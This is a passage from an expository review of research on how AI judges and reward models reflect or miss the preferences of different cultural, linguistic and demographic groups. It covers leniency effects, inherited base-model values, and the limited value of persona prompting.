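Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, built a test called Voir Dire, named after the questioning of potential jurors for bias before a trial. It has 626 AI-generated pictures of food, fashion and architecture. Half show American versions of a subject, such as a celebratory meal, and half show Chinese versions. Each picture comes with a question that has no correct answer, and raters respond on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers give the example of convenience-store food, which Americans associate with low quality and people in mainland China associate with fresh, reliable meals.

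In *Voir Dire*, five American and five mainland Chinese raters judged pictures. Agreement within each pool was high, at 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, found similar agreement among Chinese, Arab and Japanese raters of chatbot answers. But the American and Chinese pools in *Voir Dire* did not agree with each other. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both pools could tell which culture a picture showed, so they disagreed about its merits.

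Six models, three from American companies and three from Chinese ones, then rated every picture under ten different prompts. The table shows how far their ratings were from each pool's:

| Average error (points) | US pool | Chinese pool |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| American pictures | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese pictures | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The models were closer to the Chinese pool overall, but on American pictures they were slightly closer to the US pool.

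### Leniency that looks like agreement

The models rarely gave low scores. Depending on the model, 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. The US pool rated 213 pictures at 2 or below, and the models gave those pictures a 1 or 2 only 10% to 24% of the time.

Suppose US raters give a picture of a convenience-store meal a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4. A judge that gives almost everything a 4 will match the Chinese raters and be two points away from the Americans. If the two pools' ratings are reversed for a casserole, the same judge will match the Americans. Its scores are closer to those of whichever pool rates the food higher, but they don't reflect either pool's preferences.

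This follows from how the researchers measure the lean, which is the error against the US pool minus the error against the Chinese pool. If the judge's rating *m* is at least as high as the US rating *u* and the Chinese rating *c*, then:

$$\text{lean} = (m - u) - (m - c) = c - u$$

The judge's rating cancels out, so the lean depends only on how the two pools rated the picture. If a judge gave every picture a 5, the correlation between the lean and the gap *u* − *c* would therefore be exactly −1. For the six models, it was −0.72.

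The models looked closer to the Chinese pool overall because they were lenient and treated both sets of pictures alike, while the American pool gave more of the low ratings. The American raters scored Chinese pictures 2.20 points lower than American ones, and the Chinese raters scored American pictures only 0.85 points lower than Chinese ones. The models scored the two sets within 0.16 points of each other.

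### What remained after correction

Lee, Sharma and colleagues used persona prompts to test whether a real cultural lean remained once models used more of the scale. They placed each judge's ratings on a line from −1 (the Chinese pool's view) to +1 (the US pool's view). On Chinese pictures, the models averaged −0.35 across all ten prompts and −0.20 when told to answer as an American. Only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching +0.13.

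The researchers then looked for the model and prompt that best matched each pool. The smallest error was 1.26 points against the US pool on Chinese pictures and 0.96 points against the Chinese pool on American pictures. They concluded that a lean toward Chinese norms remains after the correction.

That conclusion is less certain than the leniency finding, because the American persona only partly corrected the leniency. On pictures that the US pool rated 2 or below, the persona raised the share of low ratings to between 22% and 27% at best. The judge still rated about three quarters of these pictures 3 or higher, so leniency alone could keep it on the Chinese side of the midpoint.

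Correlations are better evidence that the models really lean toward the Chinese pool, because they don't depend on whether a judge's ratings are high or low overall. All six models correlated more strongly with the Chinese pool than with the US pool. This isn't decisive, since a judge that avoids low scores can't distinguish a bad picture from a very bad one, and the US pool was stricter on most of the disputed pictures. The models also didn't match the Chinese pool well. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, the best model reached only 0.27 with the pool it matched better.

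### Worked examples and country of origin

Showing the models examples of human ratings didn't help. In a further 150,240 ratings, the researchers placed five rated pictures before each question, one for each score from 1 to 5. The share of 1s and 2s on Chinese pictures stayed at 11% to 13%, while the share of 5s rose by four to seven percentage points. The models' ratings moved further toward the Chinese pool, from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. The examples also undid about half or more of the American persona's effect.

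Switching between examples from American and Chinese raters made almost no difference. One reason may be that every set of examples contained each score exactly once, so a strict group's examples looked no stricter than a lenient group's. Five pictures are also very few for learning a group's taste.

A model's country of origin also mattered little. On Chinese pictures, the American companies' models had an average error of 1.74 against the US pool and 1.00 against the Chinese pool. The Chinese companies' models had errors of 1.92 and 0.88. After adjusting for the picture and the prompt, the American models' lean toward the Chinese pool was about 0.10 points smaller. This difference wasn't significant when measured with correlations instead of errors. Because there were only three models from each country, it could also reflect the particular companies rather than their countries.

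### Ten raters and generated pictures

The raters were all between 24 and 30, and the researchers recruited them through university social media groups. All knew both cultures well, which probably made the two pools more alike than random groups of Americans and Chinese people would be.

The choice of pictures had the opposite effect, because the researchers dropped questions that didn't divide the pools, such as how good a cup of instant noodles looks. The correlation of −0.12 therefore applies only to this test and doesn't show how far Americans and Chinese differ in general.

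To check whether the generated pictures had caused the results, the researchers repeated the test with 60 real photographs. The pools still disagreed, with a correlation of 0.06. The models' judgments were closer to the Chinese pool's by 0.18 on Chinese photographs and closer to the US pool's by 0.39 on American ones. On average, they were slightly closer to the US pool's, the reverse of the main result. Sixty photographs are too few to show that the models match American taste better, but the reversal is another reason to doubt that they have learned Chinese taste.

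Leniency would matter less for preference labels than for developers who use an AI's ratings directly as rewards. It could still matter for labels if the judge's ratings reach the top of the scale. The judge might then give a 4 to both a response that Americans rate 1 and another that they rate 3, recording a tie where Americans have a clear preference.

### Stories from five African communities

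Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, compared AI judges with people from five African communities. They generated 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with type 2 diabetes, about 40 per community. Nineteen people scored the stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for how well each fit life there. Five AI judges scored the same stories using the same guide.

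| Community | Raters | Agreement between raters | Correlation with AI judges | Raters' average score | AI judges' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 0.82–0.89 | 66 | 60–72 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 | 57 | 58–64 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.64 | 76 | 60–74 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 | 25 | 61–70 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 0.26–0.40 | 63 | 62–78 |

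The Luo and AmaXhosa raters agreed among themselves equally well, but the judges' scores correlated strongly with the Luo scores and only weakly with the AmaXhosa scores. The number of raters explains little of this difference. The formula used earlier for groups with few raters would raise the AmaXhosa correlations only to about 0.30–0.46, compared with 0.86–0.93 for the Luo. But the AmaXhosa pool was two women in their late twenties, and two other people might have scored the stories differently.

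The judges' average scores were between 58 and 78 for every community, while the human raters' averages ran from 25 to 76. As in Voir Dire, the judges used a narrow part of the scale, so whether they seemed generous or harsh depended on the raters they were compared with. They seemed far too generous toward the Xichangana stories and somewhat harsh toward the Kikuyu ones.

One Xichangana rater said the grammar of the Portuguese stories sounded Brazilian. Another objected to a patient wearing a hat at a hospital appointment, which is disrespectful in Mozambique. The Xichangana raters gave nearly all low scores, which makes any correlation with them harder to detect. Because each community rated different stories, the table can't show whether the judges understand Luo culture better than Xhosa culture or whether the Luo stories were easier to score.

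*CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) found that AI judges agreed most with people in countries where people agreed with each other, such as Nigeria. The study asked 60 people, five in each of 12 countries, whether a chatbot had shown faults such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. One scenario, from the Philippines, involved *usog*, a folk explanation for illness. The chatbot gave medical causes first but agreed to keep a log of visits and symptoms, and raters had to decide whether that encouraged the belief. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 questions, and on four questions some countries gave opposite answers. The AI judges' labels varied less from country to country than people's did.

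Ayad and colleagues describe this as defaulting to a single "modal" perspective. However, a language model wrote a separate version of each scenario for each country, so some of the differences may come from the scenarios. With five raters, one changed vote can also change the majority.

AI judges are sometimes more generous than people about culture and sometimes stricter. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash gave average scores of 0.57 and 0.51 on two criteria where a human annotator averaged 0.05, but the two agreed closely on a third. In *The Culture Within* (2026), AI judges checked responses against a written description of a country's norm and found about 49% in line with it, compared with 59% for the human annotators. Having a written norm to check may have made these judges stricter, though the studies differ in many other ways.

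### When the language changes

People in different countries also write to chatbots in different languages. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) tested whether language affects which of two responses an AI judge chooses. Yin took 419 pairs of responses in which one response followed the instructions better and had a model translate them into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four AI judges changed their verdict on 10.7% to 14.4% of comparisons when the language changed.

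For comparison, swapping the order of two English responses changed the verdict 12.1% of the time on average. Many of the verdicts that changed between languages may therefore have been close calls that any small difference could reverse. But that wouldn't explain why all four judges were most accurate in English, by 1.6 to 6 percentage points. Some of the lower accuracy in other languages could come from translations that blurred the difference between the responses. Verdicts still changed between languages nearly as often after Yin removed 19 items that an automatic check had flagged.

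When the judges compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they called a tie 82% to 98% of the time. In the remaining cases they chose the Chinese version more often, so they weren't simply favoring English.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found a preference for English in a different test. They gave seven models a correct and an incorrect answer to exam questions in 15 languages. When one answer was in English and the other in another language, most models favored the English one if the question was also in English. If the question was in the other language, the preference varied by model. The results may differ from Yin's because these models had to choose a winner, while Yin's could declare a tie. The two studies also tested mostly different models.

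When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. Because the questions had correct answers, these results show that judges make more mistakes in some languages, but they don't show that judges share English speakers' preferences. Still, a tenant who asks in Yoruba for help with late rent would probably get responses from a chatbot trained on less reliable labels.

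### Cultural errors that judges miss

A judge can be fluent in a language and still know little about how its speakers live, so *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) treats fluency and cultural knowledge as separate abilities. *JuICE* (2026) tests cultural knowledge. Forty-four people from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 chatbot responses. In one story set in Bangladesh, the character goes to a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. An Indonesian story used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

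The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors in the dataset, and 46% of the passages it marked were errors. The dataset includes errors that other AI models had found and people had confirmed. Of the errors that people found themselves, no judge found more than 48%. The six best judges found 38% to 69% of factual mistakes about a culture but only 19% to 31% of cases where a response left out essential context. When one model was given definitions and examples of each type of error, the share it found rose from 34% to 39%, but it also marked more passages that weren't errors.

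These figures depend on what counts as an error. The researchers kept only errors that every human checker accepted, and many of the annotators came from universities. A judge might be right about some errors that this group didn't recognize. But if judges miss much of what local readers notice, that could partly explain their generous scores.

### What a single agreement figure hides

Researchers often combine scores from annotators of different backgrounds into one human score. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), for example, compares AI scores with the median of four annotators' scores to account for the diversity among them. If a US pool rates a convenience-store meal 2 and a Chinese pool rates it 4, the combined rating is 3. An AI judge that rates it 3 appears to agree perfectly with people, though neither pool gave that rating.

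Averaging a judge's errors across communities can be just as misleading. GPT-5.5 scored the African stories 36 points too high for the Xichangana raters and 15 points too low for the Kikuyu raters, with smaller differences for the other three communities. Across all five, it was only 4 points too high on average. To correct for this average, a developer might subtract 4 points from every score, but that would make the Kikuyu error worse and barely reduce the Xichangana one.

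High overall agreement with people can also hide an AI judge's errors on particular kinds of answers. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), AI judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other about whether answers to riddles from different cultures were correct. But individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers.

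Lee, Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each pool separately. Their results show that this requires a check for leniency, since a judge that gave every picture a 5 would also have seemed to prefer one culture. Pairwise choices would avoid most of that problem. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues already contains such choices, so researchers could have an AI judge choose among the same responses and compare its choices with each country's.

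## What reward models reward, and where their values come from

In RLHF, a group's preferences can reach the chatbot only if the reward model's scores reflect them. Researchers can study these scores without asking a model to write anything. They have compared reward models' scores for survey answers with the answers of different groups of people. They have also compared reward models with each other and found that some of the models' preferences come from the language models they were built on.

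### From scores to an opinion distribution

Yang tested seven open-weight reward models on questions from OpinionQA, the test based on Pew polls. A reward model can't answer a question, but it can score an answer. Yang therefore paired each question with each of its options in turn and collected the scores. A formula called the softmax converts the scores *r*₁ to *r*ₙ into shares that add up to one:

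$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\exp(r_1) + \dots + \exp(r_n)}$$

One survey question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Suppose a reward model gives "definitely happen" a score of 0, "probably happen" 1, "probably not happen" 0.5 and "definitely not happen" −1. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, and dividing each by their total gives shares of 17%, 47%, 29% and 6%. With two options, this calculation is the Bradley-Terry formula. Yang treats such shares as the model's opinions and compares them with each group's answers, using the same similarity score as the earlier survey studies.

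The size of a difference between two scores depends on the scale a reward model uses, and reward models have no common unit. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) measured how much scores changed when a sentence about someone's occupation used "she" instead of "he". The average difference was about 27 points for one model and 0.002 for another.

Multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number changes the shares but not which option scores highest. The table shows the effect on the robot question for two invented groups. The divided group splits 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% across the four options, and the united group splits 5%, 65%, 25% and 5%.

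| Scores multiplied by | Model's shares | Similarity to divided group | Similarity to united group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25%, 27%, 26%, 22% | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 17%, 47%, 29%, 6% | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0%, 99%, 1%, 0% | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The model looks closer to the divided group in the first row and closer to the united group in the other two. Bradley-Terry training gives scores a unit, since a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of labelers will prefer the higher-scoring response. But some reward models use other training methods, and a gap that predicts choices between chatbot responses may not predict how people split on a poll question.

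### Which groups the scores matched

Yang compared seven reward models from around 2023 with 60 groups of Americans on 493 OpinionQA questions, and with the participants in PRISM, who rated chatbot responses. On PRISM, the fit with all participants together ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two Pythia models. The choice of model affected the fit much more than the choice of group. Some of the variation between models may only reflect the size of their scores.

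The models were more alike in which groups they matched best. For each model, Yang ranked the groups by how well the model matched them. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 across all groups. It was higher for income (0.91), political party (0.83) and age (0.80), and lower for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and US citizenship (0.05).

These averages are easiest to interpret for traits with only two groups. Two models then either rank the groups the same way, a correlation of 1, or in opposite ways, a correlation of −1. The average for sex across the 21 pairs of the seven models was 0.43, or 9/21, which means that six models were closer to one sex and one was closer to the other. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. The average for citizenship was 0.05, or 1/21, which means a five-to-two split.

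Yang concludes that the models best match people from the American South with less formal education. The models also matched people earning under $30,000 relatively well, and people with more extreme political views relatively poorly. The education finding is less secure than the income finding, because the models' rankings of the education groups agreed much less. Agreement was also weaker on PRISM, where average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the trait.

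### Why the education results differ

Yang's result seems to contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, who found that AI judges lean toward educated people, and Santurkar and colleagues, who found the same lean in OpenAI's feedback-trained models.

The age of the models can't fully explain this. OpenAI's models were older than most of Yang's, and the judges that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were newer, yet both leaned toward educated people. But several of Yang's models were weak. In a test of stereotypes, at least three of them picked a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one about equally often, so their scores for poll answers may not mean much either. Ghazaryan and Dönmez closely studied five newer reward models, and four of them preferred a relevant but stereotyped sentence to an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of cases. Such models might rank groups differently.

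The task explains part of the conflict, since most of the instruction-tuned judges leaned toward less educated people when they rated offensive comments. But the task can't explain why Yang's reward models and OpenAI's language models gave different results on questions from the same survey.

The measure is the most likely explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that a model whose answers are spread almost evenly will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. In the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA, people with low incomes were the most evenly divided income group, and moderates were the most evenly divided ideological group. Yang's models matched people with low incomes well and people with extreme views poorly, as models with nearly evenly spread answers would. This could also explain why different models ranked the groups alike, since the groups' answers stay the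 same whichever model they are compared with.

Occhipinti and colleagues guarded against this problem by also checking whether a judge's most likely rating was the group's most common one. The same check would work for reward models, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which option scores highest. Without that check, Yang's results are weak evidence that reward models share the opinions of Southerners or of people with less education.

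### Adding a group to the prompt

Yang also tested whether naming a group in the prompt would bring a reward model's scores closer to that group's answers. The prompts covered 12 traits, including age, religion and income, and used three formats. One gave a short biography, such as "I was born as a female." Another told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group. The third put a survey question about the trait, with the group's answer, before the main question.

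None of the formats reliably made the models match a group better, and most models matched better without the added text. The changes were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. On the stereotype test, the added text made two models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely.

This may be because a reward model learns to score responses, not to follow instructions. If its training data rarely included descriptions of the user, it had little chance to learn how those descriptions should affect a score. Yang's models were also small and old, so the result is weak evidence about an AI labeler that can follow detailed instructions.

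### "Love" and "Freedom"

Comparing reward models with each other avoids the problem of matching their scores to a population. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports how reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

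Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They gave ten of the highest-ranked models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The models scored words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists as answers. Some words, such as "success" and "skills", relate to "agency", the pursuit of individual goals. Others, such as "friends" and "love", relate to "communion", or relationships with other people.

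The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. These differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

For both model families, the ten highest-scoring words included more words about relationships (communion) than about achievement (agency), but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. They averaged five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models. Size could also have contributed to the difference, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the six Llama-based models had more than eight billion.

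### Tracing the difference to the base model

Christian and colleagues then examined the language models that developers turn into these reward models. They measured how likely Gemma and Llama were to answer with each word. The same difference appeared in the base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

The researchers also used the mathematics of RLHF to describe the difference between two language models as a reward. In theory, reward training changes a response's probability from *p* to *q* as follows:

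$$q = \frac{p \times \exp(\beta r)}{Z}$$

Here *r* is the reward, *β* sets how strongly rewards affect the model, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward is therefore proportional to log *q* − log *p*, apart from a constant, so we can work out which reward would turn any language model into any other.

The formula also implies that two reward models can rank responses identically and still produce different chatbots, contrary to one of Yang's arguments. The chatbots will differ if the gaps between the scores differ, unless one model's gaps are all the same multiple of the other's and the developer adjusts *β* to match.

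Very unlikely words can have huge log differences, so Christian and colleagues weighted each difference by the word's average probability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p + q}{2} \times (\log q - \log p)$$

Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.05 and Llama gives it 0.40. The score is 0.225 × 2.08, or about 0.47. If Gemma gives "Love" 0.60 and Llama gives it 0.20, the score is 0.40 × −1.10, or about −0.44.

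In the comparison of two small models, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How many labels it takes

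To separate the base model's influence from the data's, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models. They started from a Llama model with three billion parameters and a Gemma model with two billion, and used the same labels and training settings for both.

With about 77,000 preference labels, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models narrowed early in training, then stayed roughly constant without closing. Training on the labels raised the Gemma-based model's scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered its scores for communion words such as "neighbors", while it raised the Llama-based model's scores for words such as "families".

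Using a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of labels from 13,000 to 106,000. The difference shrank as the number of labels grew, and was mostly gone at about 100,000. But a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, leaned toward communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two remained even with 106,000 labels.

Another team's reward models, also built on Llama and Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 labels. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, and it may also have preserved the base model's preferences. The experiments by Christian and colleagues have a similar limitation because they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the parameters might have closed the gap with fewer labels. The figure of 100,000 is therefore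 specific to these models and methods, and it covers only two kinds of values.

### From single words to full responses

People rarely ask chatbots for one-word answers, so a preference for "Freedom" matters mainly if it affects longer responses. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long, including some of nine tokens, and found similar patterns. Other researchers have studied sentences and full responses.

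Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models, some with around 70 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", for example, a model could score either "He came here illegally" or "He is a legal citizen" higher. Models that ranked higher on RewardBench avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52, but these correlations fell to about zero among models from the same family. The base model was a better predictor of how often a reward model avoided stereotypes than its RewardBench rank was.

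Reward models that share a base model can still differ. In another test, two reward models built on Llama 3.1 scored sentences that differed only in the gender of a pronoun. One gave the male version the higher score in about 73% of pairs and the other in about 53%, even though their training data overlapped. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence lowered the first figure to about 61%. Differences in size, training and wording can therefore matter as much as a shared base model.

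Judges from different families also disagree about full responses. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges choose between answers to scientific questions, using 12,249 pairs that researchers had already labeled. An answer with many more citations than its rival (one standard deviation more than average) was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win with the human labelers and 12.8 points less likely to win with the Skywork judge. The number of citations had no clear effect on the Gemma and Qwen judges. The study doesn't show whether these differences came from the base models or from later training.

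In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) followed models through that later training. They used a theory of polite speech from cognitive science to estimate how the models balanced competing aims when choosing what to say. The balance changed most early in training, and the base model and its original training data had more lasting effects on it than the feedback dataset or the training method.

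Training on example answers can change a model's values too. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training one small Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. When they trained the same base model on synthetic instructions and answers instead, the neutral share barely moved and the supportive share rose by 15 points.

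Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on preferences rarely changes these values, because the chosen and rejected responses usually express similar ones. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that ordinary candidate responses offer labelers little choice between values. But "rarely" may be too strong, since the supportive share rose by 5 points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change with the standard method that uses a reward model. Preference training changed the models' stances more when Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset whose paired responses expressed clearly different values.

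These experiments mostly used models far smaller than the strongest current ones. The gap between "Love" and "Freedom" grew with model size in the Llama and Gemma language models, which gives some reason to expect similar differences in larger systems. But the companies that build the strongest models don't publish their reward models' scores, and they may use enough preference data to remove differences that persist in small experiments.

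### Values that no labeler supplied

If the results do carry over, a reward model trained on one group's labels won't represent only that group. Suppose a developer hires older tenants to compare responses about late rent. Their labels might teach a reward model to prefer an apologetic note to a letter about tenants' rights. But if the tenants never compared borrowing from relatives with working extra shifts, their labels would provide little information about that choice. A Gemma-based reward model might then favor asking family for help, while a Llama-based one trained on the same labels favored extra shifts, even though the tenants had expressed neither preference.

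Collecting more labels from the group would help, especially if the responses differed in the values they expressed, but it could take a large number. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset averages about 47,000 comparisons per country. A developer who used it to train a separate reward model for each country would have, on average, less than half of the roughly 100,000 labels that Christian and colleagues needed to make reward models built on Llama and Gemma converge.

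Replacing the tenants with an AI labeler would add another source of values, because the labeler's own training would affect which responses it chose. The reward model would learn from those choices while keeping some preferences from its own base model. Even if the labeler agreed with older tenants on every pair, the reward model could still favor the extra shifts because its developer had started from Llama.

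## Telling a judge which group to represent

A developer who wants labels that reflect older tenants' preferences could recruit older tenants or, much more cheaply, prompt an AI judge to answer as a 68-year-old renter. In most tests on ratings of single texts, this persona prompting works unreliably, and it sometimes makes the judge's ratings less like those of the group in the prompt. If it worked well, developers would have little reason to pay annotators from each group.

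### Scoring the judge with and without a profile

Occhipinti and colleagues tested persona prompting on the same 23 open-weight models they had studied as default judges. Before the question, they added a short profile such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White." Each profile gave one or two traits out of gender, age, race and education. The researchers scored the judge's answer against the real ratings of the group in the profile. They then scored the same judge's answer without the profile against the same ratings, and took the difference:

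$$\Delta s = s_{\text{with profile}} - s_{\text{without profile}}$$

A positive number means that the profile brought the judge closer to the group.

Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. When Llama 70B was given a man's profile, its score against the men's ratings rose from 0.76 to 0.91, while a woman's profile raised its score against the women's ratings only from 0.64 to 0.67.

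The woman's profile led the judge to give "not offensive at all" a probability of 0.84, though only two of the four women chose that rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's mean rating fell from 0.62 to 0.05, which was further from the women's mean of 0.375, yet the similarity score improved slightly.

### Gains for some groups and losses for others

Profiles helped 10 of the 11 base models, with an average gain of 0.014. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, for an average effect near zero. The result for instruction-tuned models matters more in practice because developers normally use them as judges. Larger models matched people better overall, but they gained no more from profiles than smaller ones.

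The average was near zero because profiles had opposite effects for different groups. They moved instruction-tuned judges closer to white annotators, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, and further from Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, though the results for education don't fit that description very well.

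Most of the harm occurred on the offensiveness task. Telling an instruction-tuned judge to answer as a Black annotator lowered its fit to Black annotators by 0.074, and telling it to answer as a Black woman lowered its fit to Black women by 0.087. By comparison, default judges on this task were 0.023 closer to white annotators than to Black annotators. A developer who used the Black annotator profile to close that gap would have reduced the judge's fit to Black annotators by about three times the size of the gap. On the politeness task, no minority group's profile did any harm.

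The researchers also tried an interview format, in which the judge states its own race or age before answering. The loss for Black annotators grew slightly, and the average effect became negative for all 16 groups, including white people and men. The gains for white people and men thus depended on the wording of the prompt, while the loss for Black annotators appeared with both wordings.

The size of the losses is less certain than their direction. For Black women on offensiveness, the 95% interval runs from 0.051 to 0.132. The ratings come from POPQUORN, where only a few dozen Black people rated offensiveness, only some of them women.

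### Why the ratings moved the wrong way

If a judge is otherwise accurate, an accurate profile of a group would shift its ratings by as much as the group's ratings differ from everyone's. The table compares the shift with that difference for instruction-tuned models rating offensiveness, where one step on the five-point scale equals 0.25.

| Group | Group's ratings compared with the overall mean | Change in the judges' ratings with the profile |
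|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Black women | +0.061 | +0.104 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

Giving the judges the profile of a Black annotator exaggerated a real difference by about half. Women's ratings of the comments were almost exactly average, yet their profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.039. Asian annotators rated politeness 0.027 below average, but their profile raised the judges' ratings by 0.029. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile triggers a stereotype, in this case that women and Black people take offense more easily.

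But exaggeration can't account for most of the harm. The profile for Black annotators overshot the real difference by 0.028, while the similarity score fell by 0.074. If a profile moves all of a judge's ratings in the same direction, the score can't fall by more than the size of the move, which was 0.080 here. Nearly all of that move must then have been away from Black annotators' ratings. This would happen if the judges were already at least as strict as Black annotators before getting the profile.

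Suppose people rate a comment 0.30 on average, Black annotators rate it 0.35, and the default judge also rates it 0.35. The profile raises the judge's rating to 0.43, which is 0.08 too high. A shift of 0.05, the actual difference between Black annotators and the average, would also have made this judge worse, because it was already too strict relative to the average and happened to match Black annotators.

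The other results fit this explanation. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised offensiveness ratings, the worse the judge's fit became (a correlation of −0.93). Default judges rate the politeness of emails far too low, so almost anything that raised those ratings improved the fit (a correlation of +0.75). Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction the group really differed, about what chance would produce.

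The gains for base models may have the same cause. Without a profile, these models overestimated how offensive comments were, and most profiles lowered their ratings. The woman's profile lowered them by 0.026, which brought them closer to women's ratings even though women's ratings were no lower than average.

An irrelevant profile can help separate the effect of naming a group from the effect of adding any profile. Schäfer and colleagues used such placebos, for example telling the model that it was an annotator who lived in house number 5. They still found notable effects of gender, race and age, so models do respond to the group in the prompt, though the results above show that they can do so without resembling that group.

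### Random examples worked better than profiles

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, found similar problems in eight models, including several large commercial ones. They used 1,000 ratings each from POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness tasks and measured how far a model's average for each demographic group was from that group's real average. Each model labeled the texts with a plain prompt, with the annotator's profile, and with a few labeled examples but no profile. The table gives the average error on offensiveness in percentage points:

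| Model | Plain prompt | With a profile | With labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15.1 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9 | 64.3 | 21.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 34.1 |

Profiles increased the error for six of the eight models. People rated about 32% of the comments offensive, so Llama's error of 64 points means it labeled nearly all of them offensive. On politeness, profiles reduced the error for four models and increased it for the other four.

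The labeled examples reduced the offensiveness error for every model except Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers chose the examples at random, so they contained no special information about the group being estimated, but they did show the judge roughly how often people find comments offensive. The examples in the Voir Dire test, which didn't help, lacked that information. If a judge is far too strict with everyone, correcting that strictness can bring its judgments closer to a group's than describing the group does.

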